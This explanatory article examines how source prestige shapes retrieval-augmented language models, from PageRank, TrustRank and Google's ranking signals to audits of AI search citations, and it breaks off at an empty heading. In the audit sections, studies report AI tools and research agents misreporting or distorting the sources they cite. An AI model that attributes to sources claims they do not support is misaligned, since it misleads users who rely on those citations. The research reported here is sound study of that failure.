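# Source prestige in retrieval-augmented language models and its effect on accuracy

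## What is a prestige heuristic, and where can it enter a retrieval pipeline?

Many AI systems answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step fetches relevant pages, software adds them to a language model's input, and the model writes an answer from them, often with links. Without retrieval, the model relies on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Fetched pages often disagree, and the system must then favour some over others. It can do this by prestige, which is a source's standing in the eyes of others, as shown by its name, links, audience, citations or official status, regardless of whether a given claim is true. A prestige heuristic is a rule that favours a claim because of its source's prestige instead of the evidence for the claim. An engineer may write such a rule, or a model may learn one in training without anyone intending it.

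### The toaster question

In February 2012, a group of British students edited the Wikipedia article on toasters to say that one of them, Alan MacMasters, had invented the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. A year later, one of the students wrote a biography of the fictitious inventor, with a doctored portrait. Newspapers repeated the story, and the hoaxer and other editors then cited the newspaper stories on Wikipedia as support. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and the Scottish government's Brand Scotland website listed the toaster as an example of national inventiveness, according to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a news report of November 2022.

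In July 2022 a teenager noticed that someone had altered the portrait. Members of a forum called Wikipediocracy then worked out that the whole biography was false, and in August the forum's blog published an interview with the hoaxer. The online magazine Input described the blog as the work of a small crew of Wikipedia critics. In mid-October the government website Brand Scotland still credited MacMasters with inventing the toaster, which has no single inventor; various people and companies developed its parts between 1890 and 1920. So for about two months, an obscure blog was a more reliable source on this subject than a government website.

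Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where two retrieved documents, or a document and the model's parametric knowledge, give incompatible answers. The toaster hoax could cause both kinds of conflict at once, since a model trained on Wikipedia text from the years when the hoax was online would have learned the false claim.

Suppose a RAG system works from a copy of the web made in September 2022. The system could drop the blog post at several stages before it answers.

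The blog has to be in the index, the store of pages that the system can search. A crawler follows links from page to page, and software splits the pages into passages and stores them in the index. Crawling costs money, so operators set priorities. If they start with popular or well-linked sites, or admit only an approved list of publishers, the blog may never be indexed, and then no later stage of the pipeline can retrieve it.

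The retriever then compares the question with the passages in the index and returns, say, the hundred best matches. A retriever that scores only similarity in wording or meaning ignores prestige. One that uses a web search engine's ranking may well factor it in, because search engines have long used link authority, a score computed from the links that point to a page (PageRank is the best-known version). But a low rank does not prove that a prestige heuristic was used. The blog post might have ranked below the government page on wording alone, because its title, "Wikipedia's credibility is toast", is a poor match for a question about who invented the toaster.

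A reranker, usually a slower and more thorough model, reads the question together with each candidate and keeps perhaps five. Prestige can enter here through the web addresses in the reranker's input, or through training on users' clicks if users click on names they know. Designers can also add it deliberately. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had language models score the authority of each retrieved source and passed only the highest-scoring sources to the model that wrote the answer.

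That last model is the generator. Suppose it receives both passages, each with a source label, which is text that indicates where a passage comes from, such as a publisher's name, a web address or the word "verified". The generator may process the blog's full account and still write that MacMasters invented the toaster, because the other passage bears a government's name. Experimenters can isolate this step by changing only the labels. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used this method and found that most of the open models tested favour governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

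Citation is the last stage, and prestige can affect it without making the answer wrong. By late November, a system could have taken the facts from the blog and linked to the BBC. The answer would be true and the source sound, but the people who did the work would lose credit and visitors, and the reader would be a step further from the hoaxer's own account.

Small biases compound across the stages of a pipeline. As a hypothetical example, if a government page has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of the index, the retriever and the reranker, and a blog post has an 80 per cent chance, then the government page reaches the generator 73 per cent of the time and the blog post 51 per cent. In about half of all runs, the generator would not receive the blog post, so its ability to weigh evidence could not help. An experiment that gives a model both passages therefore measures only the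 generator stage, while a count of the links in finished answers measures the combined effect of all the stages without showing which ones caused it.

### Five words that studies run together

Prestige is distinct from popularity, credibility and accuracy. Popularity is the size of a source's audience, measured by visits, followers or circulation. It can give a source prestige, though a specialist journal may have plenty of prestige and few readers. Credibility is how believable a person or model judges a source to be, so two readers can differ about the same page. Accuracy is whether an individual claim or answer is true, so even a source with an excellent record can make a false claim.

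Authority is the most ambiguous of the five terms, because it can mean recognised knowledge, official power or, in web search, a score computed from links. These meanings are easily confused. Yao and colleagues take their definition from the literature on recognised knowledge, which holds that people trust sources they believe to be knowledgeable, but they measure the authority of web domains by PageRank. For entities, which are basketball players, films and songs, they count the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on each one. That count measures how famous a song is, which seems to have little to do with whether it is a knowledgeable source.

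Working from domain names alone, the best of the five models that Yao and colleagues tested ranked sites in an order that correlated with PageRank at about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that a model can tell which sites are well linked, but it does not show whether the model can tell which sites are accurate.

### What research on people established

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the basic experiment. Students in a Yale history course read a booklet of four short articles on disputed topics, each followed by the name of an author or periodical. Some booklets attributed an article to a trusted source, while others attributed the same article to a distrusted one. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist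 Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1 per cent had rated trustworthy.

When an article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0 per cent of readings moved the student's opinion towards the article's position (moves towards it minus moves away), compared with 6.6 per cent when the name was distrusted. The two groups learned the facts in the articles about equally well, scoring 84.0 and 81.5 per cent on a quiz, but differed in whether they accepted the material. The effect varied a good deal by topic. The gap was 36 points on submarines, while on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist moved slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did.

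Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving both at roughly 12 to 14 per cent. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting what they remembered with where they had read it. They did not expect the effect of the source to fade in the same way when its name stays attached to the statement. A RAG generator receives the name and the statement together whenever its input includes source labels.

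The study has limits that recur in research on language models. Its main analysis rests on 61 students. Every version named a source, so the experiment cannot distinguish a boost for Oppenheimer from a penalty for *Pravda*. Nobody scored the students' opinions as true or false, so the study established a preference but did not measure error.

The library scholar Patrick Wilson coined the term "cognitive authority" in 1983 for the influence of people whose word others take seriously on a subject, as distinct from the administrative authority of those who can give orders. *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (Rieh, 2009) explains that cognitive authority is a relation between people, so an expert whom nobody has noticed has none. It comes in degrees and applies only within a particular sphere. People also grant it to those who are trusted by people they already trust. By this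 account, Brand Scotland had administrative authority and perhaps some cognitive authority on Scottish trade and culture, but no special claim to be believed on the history of kitchen appliances. A prestige heuristic is most likely to go wrong when it treats a source's standing in one sphere as a reason to trust it in another.

Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, sorted credibility into four types by where it comes from. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, such as one with a web address ending in .org, an example from Fogg's later book *Persuasive Technology*. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, through prizes, titles and, on the web, links. Surface credibility comes from a quick look, and experienced credibility comes from a source being right over time. Prestige covers most of presumed and reputed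 credibility. Experienced credibility tracks accuracy most directly, but a generator that processes text from a domain once, in a single input, has no record of its own for that domain unless a designer supplies one.

Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, describe a "reputation heuristic", a shortcut by which web users choosing between two sources believe the one whose name they recognise. In earlier work by the same researchers, people rated news organisations' sites highest and personal sites lowest, but UC Santa Barbara, their university, reported that these ratings seemed to depend more on design, complexity and depth of content than on familiarity with the site's operator. A preference for famous sites may therefore partly be a preference for how those sites look and what they contain. Separating the two requires an experiment that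 keeps the page the same and changes only the named source.

### Why the shortcut is reasonable

Readers can reasonably rely on such cues. They consult a text because they do not know the answer, so they cannot test the text against what they know. Rieh explains that they rely instead on Wilson's indirect tests: who wrote it, who published it, what type of work it is, and whether it sounds plausible. Reputation deserves some weight among these because it summarises other people's dealings with a source over time. Metzger and Flanagin also point to growing evidence that quick rules can do as well as laborious ones. The philosopher John Hardwig went further in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that a layman can have good reason to believe something simply by having good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it, and that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to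 think for oneself".

But Hardwig's argument holds only if someone along the chain has the evidence. In the toaster case nobody did, because the chain from Brand Scotland ended at a student's joke.

Careful readers make this mistake too. A writer at McGill University admits accepting, without looking further, the story that a misplaced decimal point gave spinach its reputation for iron, because the author had a stellar reputation and a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* seemed to agree. The criminologist Mike Sutton searched for the original studies in *Spinach Iron and Popeye* (2010), published in the little-known *Internet Journal of Criminology*. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, concluded from his work that the citations lead nowhere. The spinach case is less settled than the toaster case, since *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2019)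 lists both the decimal error and its debunking among the competing accounts.

A generator, like a lay reader, cannot visit an archive or phone a witness, but it can more easily process every retrieved passage in full. The blog post contained an interview with the man who made MacMasters up, while Brand Scotland gave no evidence for its claim. When passages differ that much in evidence, there is less excuse for judging them by the name of the source.

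### Preference, harm and net cost

It takes separate evidence to show that models prefer prestigious sources, that this preference causes errors, and that it causes more errors than it prevents.

Researchers can detect a preference by swapping the source labels, keeping the content the same, and checking whether the model's choice changes. This test doesn't require a true answer. Schuster and colleagues used invented people and places, with two equally plausible values for each fact. This design isolates the preference but cannot reveal a mistake, because neither value is correct.

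To show that a source label harms accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, so they can find cases that the model gets right without the label and wrong with it. Tseng and Fogg use "gullibility error" for believing a source that does not deserve belief and "incredulity error" for rejecting one that does. A system that sides with Brand Scotland against the blog makes both errors at once.

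The net effect of source labels on accuracy depends on how many answers they correct as well as how many they make wrong. Suppose a model faces 1,000 conflicts between a famous source and an obscure one, and picks the right side 70 per cent of the time from the passages alone, whichever source is right. Once labels are added, it always defers to the famous source. If that source is right in 800 of the conflicts, 140 correct answers become wrong and 240 wrong answers become correct, so accuracy rises to 80 per cent. If the famous source is right in only 600, 280 correct answers become wrong and 180 wrong answers become correct, so accuracy falls to 60 per cent. In general, complete deference improves accuracy when the famous source is right more often than the model would be without the label. The model's preference for the famous source is the same in both cases. The flip rate, which is the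 share of questions first answered correctly that the model gets wrong once a source endorses the wrong answer, is also 100 per cent in both, so it doesn't show whether the labels raised or lowered accuracy.

The choice of test questions can therefore determine the result. Yao and colleagues report that filtering sources by authority largely improved the accuracy of answers to 120 yes-or-no questions. Their opening example asks whether drinking water with meals harms digestion, a question on which the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, correctly contradicts lifestyle blogs. They drew the questions from fields such as medicine and current affairs, where they expected low-authority sources to be plausible but wrong. Questions about cases like the toaster hoax would have given the opposite result. To estimate the net effect on accuracy for real users, researchers would need to test each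 kind of conflict between sources in proportion to how often users encounter it.

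## How do search engines score the authority of a site?

Search engines were scoring prestige two decades before RAG existed, and many RAG systems now get their documents from search engines. The scores are based mainly on links. Kleinberg argued in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* that anyone who links to a page has "in some measure conferred authority" on it, but he noted exceptions, since many links are only menu items or paid advertisements.

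### PageRank

Google's founders and two Stanford colleagues described the best-known link score in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). For a page p, the formula is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum runs over every page q that links to p. PR(q) is the score of q, and L(q) is the number of pages q links to, so q divides its influence equally among those pages. The first term gives every page the same small minimum score.

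The paper compares this to an imaginary surfer who clicks at random. With probability d, the surfer follows a link on the current page, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. PR(p) is the share of time the surfer spends on page p in the long run. Because each page's score depends on other pages' scores, software starts with equal values and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

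Suppose the web has three pages. A and B each link to C, and C links to A. The first term of each page's score is 0.15/3, or 0.05. No page links to B, so B scores 0.05. A scores 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C), and C scores 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A) + PR(B)). Solving the two equations gives about 0.46 for A and 0.49 for C. A scores nearly as high as C with only one incoming link because that link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else.

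Suppose that A and C credit Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster, and only B correctly reports that he never existed. These claims don't affect the scores, because the formula has no term for what a page contains. If C's owner added a link to B, B's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.26 and A's would fall from 0.46 to 0.26, although every claim on every page stayed the same. The 1998 paper presented PageRank as "effectively measuring the human interest and attention devoted to" pages, which is a claim about prestige. The score tracks accuracy only as far as people tend to link to accurate pages, and whether they do has to be tested.

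### Hubs and authorities

PageRank gives each page one score for all queries, while Kleinberg's method, from the same period, calculates new scores for each topic. It begins with an ordinary text search and keeps the top 200 pages. It then adds the pages they link to and up to 50 pages that link to each of them, which usually makes a collection of 1,000 to 5,000 pages. Links between pages on the same domain are mostly for navigation, so the method discards them.

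Each page in the collection gets two weights. Its authority weight is the sum of the hub weights of the pages that link to it, and its hub weight is the sum of the authority weights of the pages it links to. A good hub is like a well-chosen reading list. The software rescales the weights and repeats both sums until the weights stabilize.

Kleinberg found that counting links within the collection was not enough to identify authoritative pages. For the query "java", the most-linked pages included two good sites about the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. Hubs help to remove such pages, because people who link to one Java site tend to link to others, while links to a popular bookshop come from pages on all kinds of subjects.

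In the three-page web, C becomes the top authority, A and B tie as the best hubs, and B's authority weight is zero. A's authority weight shrinks towards zero because its only incoming link is from C, a poor hub. PageRank scored A nearly as high as C. The two methods rate A differently from the same links, so the term "link authority" is ambiguous unless the formula is specified.

Scoring by topic fits Patrick Wilson's view that cognitive authority holds only within a particular sphere. It can also find pages that a text search misses. Kleinberg saw no reason to expect Honda's home page to contain the words "automobile manufacturers", for example. The Wikipediocracy post could enter the collection if any of the first 200 pages linked to it, but it would still need links from good hubs to score well.

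### TrustRank

A spammer can raise a page's PageRank by creating thousands of worthless pages that link to it. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a defence based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person inspects a small set of "seed" sites and approves the good ones. TrustRank then scores pages as PageRank does, except that only the approved seeds receive the minimum score that PageRank shares among all pages. Trust spreads from the seeds along links and weakens with each step.

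The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites in the index of AltaVista, a search engine of the time. One of them inspected 1,250 candidate seeds and approved 178. They then divided the sites into 20 bands by PageRank, and again by TrustRank, and checked a sample by hand. Spam made up almost 20 per cent of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank band, while the top five TrustRank bands contained virtually none.

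That is strong evidence against spam, but "good" in this study meant free of spam, and nobody checked whether the sites' claims were true. The seeds also had to have a clearly identifiable authority behind them, such as a government, an educational institution or a company, so a site like Brand Scotland could have qualified. The rule was meant to pick sites that would last, but it also favored prestigious institutions in the choice of seeds.

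More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so their TrustRank was zero unless they were seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not think it critical to separate the good sites from the bad ones in this group, since they ranked low in search results anyway. But this makes correct pages on unknown sites hard to find, because they rank low and TrustRank does not distinguish them from bad ones.

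The three-page web shows how the choice of seed matters (scores rounded):

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank, C as only seed | TrustRank, B as only seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| B (right) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C (wrong) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even when the inspector trusts only B, B ranks last because it passes most of its trust to C. The formula counts B's link to C as an endorsement, though B may well have linked to C to debunk it.

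### What Google uses now

The US government's antitrust case against Google made some details of its ranking public. In one exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's notes titled *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak puts the number of raw signals at over 100 and confirms that PageRank still feeds into page quality. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim describes PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source. This description sounds closer to TrustRank than to the 1998 PageRank formula, though Google has not published the current calculation.

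According to Kim, links affect ranking in two ways. They are one of three basic ingredients of "topicality", the measure of how well a page matches a query, along with the words on the page and users' clicks. They also contribute, through PageRank, to a separate quality score, which Kim equated with trustworthiness. This score is largely fixed in advance and depends mostly on the site rather than the query. A new page on a well-regarded site can therefore start with an advantage before anyone has checked its claims.

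Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling treated PageRank as only one component of a complex quality score, PPC Land reported. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* quotes trial testimony in which Nayak explained that, early in ranking, topicality, PageRank and other signals are used together to reduce tens of thousands of candidate documents to a few hundred.

It makes sense to score quality separately from relevance, because a page devoted to denying an event can match a question about it very well. Nayak recalled reports that the query "did the Holocaust occur" had returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result. Google changed its ranking so that reliable results would come first, and in this case the better-regarded sources were also the accurate ones.

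### What the quality raters do

Google also has people judge its results. Outside companies employ these raters, who numbered about 16,000 in 2023 according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). They follow Google's public manual, *General Guidelines* (2025). For each query and result, a rater gives two grades. "Needs Met" measures how well the result serves the person searching. "Page Quality" covers the main content, the reputation of the site and its creators, and the page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T.

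Authoritativeness is the closest of the four E-E-A-T qualities to prestige. It roughly means being known as a source to turn to on a subject. In help text reposted in *Google E-E-A-T and the Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), Google calls trust the most important of the four and adds that a page need not show all the others. For example, a page might be helpful because of its author's first-hand experience. By that standard, an interview with the toaster hoaxer would be helpful even on an obscure blog.

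Accuracy has become more prominent in Google's guidance. Since March 2024, raters have had to treat significant factual errors as a sign of an untrustworthy page. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google added a passage to its advice for site owners that lists accuracy, effort, originality and skill among the things raters assess in a page's main content. Raters still have to find out what is accurate, and they cannot do original research on every page. Anyone who checked the MacMasters story before the hoax was exposed would have found plenty of published support for it.

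Google says that ratings "don't directly impact how a page or site appears in Search", and that it uses them to measure how well its systems work. E-E-A-T itself is not a specific ranking factor either. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable.

Raters may still have a large indirect influence on rankings. Google pools their ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for a whole set of queries, and engineers compare that score with and without a proposed change. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. According to company figures reported by Rijo, Google ran 124,942 side-by-side comparisons of this kind in 2023, which, together with other tests, led to 4,781 changes. According to Kim's notes, for most signals engineers also fit a curve to data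 that include page content, clicks and raters' labels. One rater's low score for an obscure blog therefore doesn't affect that blog's ranking, but thousands of similar ratings can change the formula that ranks all blogs.

### The scores that marketing firms sell

The "domain authority" that website owners often talk about is usually a score from a marketing software company, such as Moz's Domain Authority, which runs from 1 to 100. These companies crawl the web themselves and analyse the links they find to predict how well a site will rank in search results. Google has a separate site-level quality score, which it keeps private.

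Researchers can also blur the distinction between Google's scores and those of outside services. Yao and colleagues found that their models ranked domains in roughly PageRank order. They describe their reference scores as Google Toolbar PageRank, a public 0-to-10 rating that Google withdrew in 2016, but they obtained the scores through public tools for search marketers and cite the website of Open PageRank, an outside service. Their result therefore does not show that the models agree with the authority scores Google uses today.

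### How link authority reaches a language model

Prestige enters a RAG system most directly through a search engine's ranked results. A system that keeps the first ten pages is using pages ranked by some mix of relevance and prestige, even if the generator never receives a link score.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of Nayak's call, the Gemini app and Google's cloud service Vertex AI can use a product called FastSearch to ground answers, meaning to base them on retrieved documents. The notes cite FastSearch as a demonstration of the quality of RankEmbed, a model that converts the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares the lists. RankEmbed is very fast and works well on common queries, but can do poorly on rare ones. Link authority may therefore have a different weight in Gemini's sources than in ordinary Google results, and Google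 has not published either figure.

A reranker can bring in link authority without any link data if its input includes web addresses. Yao and colleagues gave their models domain names, sometimes with a snippet of text from the page. Adding the snippet usually made the models' rankings less like PageRank. The correlation between PageRank and the largest model's scores for a list of sites fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and for a smaller model from the same family it fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Because the name alone was the better clue to prestige, removing addresses from the reranker's input would probably remove much of this effect.

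Those models had no access to data on the web's links, so they must have learned in training which names are prominent, presumably because people mention, quote and recommend well-linked sites more often. Training is thus a third route, and it can affect the reranker and the generator even when the retriever ignores prestige. Training is also partly separate from search. Google's documentation now distinguishes training from grounding, and publishers can restrict some AI uses of their pages through a control called Google-Extended. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that using this control does not remove a site from search results or affect its ranking.

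A developer can also build a private index instead of using a search engine, and compare texts only by meaning. This kind of retriever doesn't use links, so B could come first in the three-page web. Moving a passage to a more famous domain would not change its score, unless the address is part of the text that the software converts into numbers.

Even a retriever with no link score in its code could learn to favour the kind of writing that prestigious sites publish. This could happen if developers train it on records of what people clicked, because an earlier ranking had already influenced those choices. Nayak described a version of this problem at Google, where an early signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. The link's position on the page biased the measure, and using it uncorrected would have reinforced the existing order.

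## Do AI search tools favour high-status sites when they cite?

AI search tools tend to cite the more popular sites among those their own searches return, but most of them cite less popular sites than those on an ordinary page of Google results. Both findings come from audits, in which researchers collect the links these tools give users and look up the sites. Audits describe real products, but the researchers don't control which pages a tool finds, so the results are hard to explain.

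### Which search results end up cited

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The users requested their chat histories under European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated them to the study. For many of the web searches in these conversations, the researchers could compare the addresses the search returned with those the answer cited.

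The team also picked 1,000 opening prompts from the ChatGPT histories. Half of the prompts had originally triggered a web search. The team sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each of the four companies through the companies' APIs.

The citation rate is the share of search-result addresses that the answer goes on to cite:

| Company | Donated chats | Replayed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; GPT-5.3-chat) | 13.3% | 10.6% |
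| Anthropic (Claude; Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| xAI (Grok; Grok-4.3) | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | no figure |

The ChatGPT figure for donated chats is based on about 1.2 million addresses. Grok's rate was 14 times as high in the replays as in the donated chats. The questions, model versions and built-in instructions could all differ between the two settings, so a citation rate describes a model only in the set-up where it was measured.

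The rate also depends on which pages count as found. *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, gives a rate of 50 per cent and adds that ChatGPT probably never opened some of the uncited pages. Search logs may also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), which covers 13,929 conversations, reports that some companies, OpenAI in particular, seem to remove pages from their logs before releasing the logs.

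Amani and colleagues then looked up each domain's Tranco rank, a public ranking of web domains by popularity. Across the platforms, cited pages came from more popular domains than the search results as a whole. They describe these domains as "more authoritative", but Tranco measures popularity. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results of both ChatGPT and Grok, and almost anyone can post on either site. Because Tranco ranks whole domains, careful and careless Reddit comments get the same rank, as do papers in strong and weak journals on the same publisher's site.

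The paper shows the gap in a graph but doesn't estimate its size. Some cited addresses came from the models' parametric knowledge instead of the search, and these belonged to especially popular domains. These addresses made up only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's citations, so they probably explain little of the gap.

A more serious problem is that the comparison appears to pool all the questions. Suppose health searches return 100 pages, 60 of them from popular sites, and the answers cite 30 of the 100. Hobby searches return another 100 pages, 20 of them from popular sites, and the answers cite 10. If the tool picks at random within each subject, it will cite about 18 popular health pages and 2 popular hobby pages. Popular sites then make up 40 per cent of the pages found but 50 per cent of the pages cited, even though the tool has no preference for them.

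### AI tools against ordinary search

In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues put the same 11,500 queries to ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews (the summaries that Google places above its results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). On the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources, the 1,000 most popular domains supplied 37.8 per cent of Google's ordinary results, 36.5 per cent of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9 per cent of Gemini's. The gap was wider for the source listed first, where the shares were 52.7, 40.0 and 32.6 per cent. Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites.

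Blocking by publishers explains part of Gemini's result. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which had used the Google-Extended control to keep their pages out of it. The popularity gap remained when Grossman and colleagues accounted for this blocking in a regression. AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, although the control does not apply to AI Overviews.

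Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google with five AI systems on 4,706 queries. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89 per cent were among the million most popular domains, compared with 81 to 86 per cent for the AI systems. GPT-4o with an optional search tool had the lowest share, and it also took slightly fewer of its sites from the 1,000 most popular domains than Google did (35 against 38 per cent). But the sites it cited from within the top million had a median popularity rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google's, so whether its sources were more popular than Google's depends on the measure. It also cited few pages, because it often answered without searching.

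The choice of ordinary search engine matters too. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries, most of them based on trending topics, to six AI tools and to both Google and Bing:

| Engine | Median Tranco rank of its sources |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
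| Bing | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

Five of the six AI tools used less popular sites than Google, but only three used less popular sites than Bing. The common claim that AI search favours obscure sites therefore holds mainly in comparison with Google.

The AI tools gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 for the ordinary search engines, but spread them slightly more evenly across domains. Thirty-seven per cent of the domains in the study appeared only in AI answers.

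This variety did not make the sources more credible, according to the ratings Zhang and colleagues used from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Bing scored highest, ChatGPT and Gemini scored below Google, and the other four tools fell in between. ChatGPT thus had the most popular sources and some of the lowest-rated. But a few big sites largely determine these scores. Wikipedia, with its middling rating, made up about a third of all the rated results, and 28 per cent of Bing's were pages on bing.com. The ratings also cover mainly news sites, and they grade a whole outlet, not the cited page.

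Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for questions about American politicians. Sites of questionable credibility made up 10.6 per cent of the rated sources in ordinary search, 11.4 per cent in AI Overviews and 15.0 per cent in Gemini. About half of the sources had no rating.

The mix of sites that ChatGPT cites can change within weeks. *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (Axios, 2026) reports that Reddit's share fell from 3.83 to 0.52 per cent in August 2026, according to Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, though Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports falls of up to 90 per cent for major publishers whose Google rankings held steady. Ahrefs data suggest a move towards primary sources. Government health sites, research sites and regulators rose in ChatGPT's American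 citation rankings while explainers fell (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*). A publisher's prestige seldom changes that fast, so a change in how ChatGPT searches or selects sources is the likelier cause.

### How both patterns can hold

An AI search tool can favour popular sites when it chooses which pages to cite and still link to them less often than Google does. Suppose four of the ten results on Google's first page are from very popular sites. An AI tool runs several searches on the same question and finds 40 pages, eight of them from very popular sites. It cites ten pages, including three of those eight. The tool favoured very popular sites, because they make up 20 per cent of the pages it found and 30 per cent of those it cited, but they make up 40 per cent of Google's results.

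Real tools do gather pools of this size. In the donated chats, ChatGPT ran about three searches per prompt and collected 43 addresses on average. Grok may show both patterns. The sites it cited were more popular than those in its own search results in Amani and colleagues' study, and less popular than those in Google's results in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the two studies used different questions at different times, and 82 per cent of Grok's answers in Zhang's study cited no website.

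Comparing the pages a tool cites with those it retrieved is the better way to measure how the model chooses among pages it already has. Comparing its citations with Google's results measures the combined effect of every stage. Google is also not a neutral standard, because it ranks pages partly by link authority. A tool could cite less popular sites than Google does and still favour popular sites over equally useful but less popular ones.

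Comparing cited pages with the other retrieved pages can miss a preference that acts before retrieval. Ray (2026) reports in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* that ChatGPT restricts some of its searches to already trusted sites, perhaps to avoid spam. If every retrieved page comes from a trusted site, the cited pages will look no more prestigious than the rest, even if the search strongly favoured prestigious sites.

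### Suitable sources and faithful answers

A popular site may still be the wrong source for a question, and an answer may misreport a good source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Verified Misguidance*. They gave ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then downloaded the cited pages where they could and had a language model grade 761,495 citations.

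In 27.1 per cent of the citations, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 30.6 per cent, the answer misreported the source, either by distorting it or by attributing to it something it did not contain. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 cited official institutions in 41.8 per cent of its citations and unsuitable types of source in only 8.0 per cent, but it misreported its sources in 42.3 per cent. Claude Haiku misreported its sources in only 12.3 per cent of its citations, but cited unsuitable types in 30.1 per cent. A link to an official page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence beside it.

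Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same weakness in research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. With leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent led to pages on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims attached to them. More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent.

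The suitability grades are partly grades for prestige. Seo and colleagues scored each citation from a fixed table of subjects and source types, which they checked with panels of experts. Under this table, a medical blog fails whatever it says. The table is a sensible rule of thumb, but the 27.1 per cent figure counts departures from that rule, and some of those pages may have been accurate. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical pages that AI Overviews cite, also includes prestige in its scoring. A page passes its authorship test by naming a qualified author or reviewer, or by being on a trusted health site. Researchers can't use such scores to find out whether prestigious pages are better, because prestige is already part of the score.

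In the study by Seo and colleagues, differences between companies accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in source suitability, and larger models cited much the same types of source as smaller ones from the same company. Perplexity's reasoning model misreported its sources far less often than its standard model (18.0 against 34.1 per cent), yet their suitability scores differed by less than two points. Both results would make sense if the search system largely determines which kinds of source appear. But models from one company also share training methods and data, so the company effect could come partly from the models themselves.

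### Other explanations for a preference

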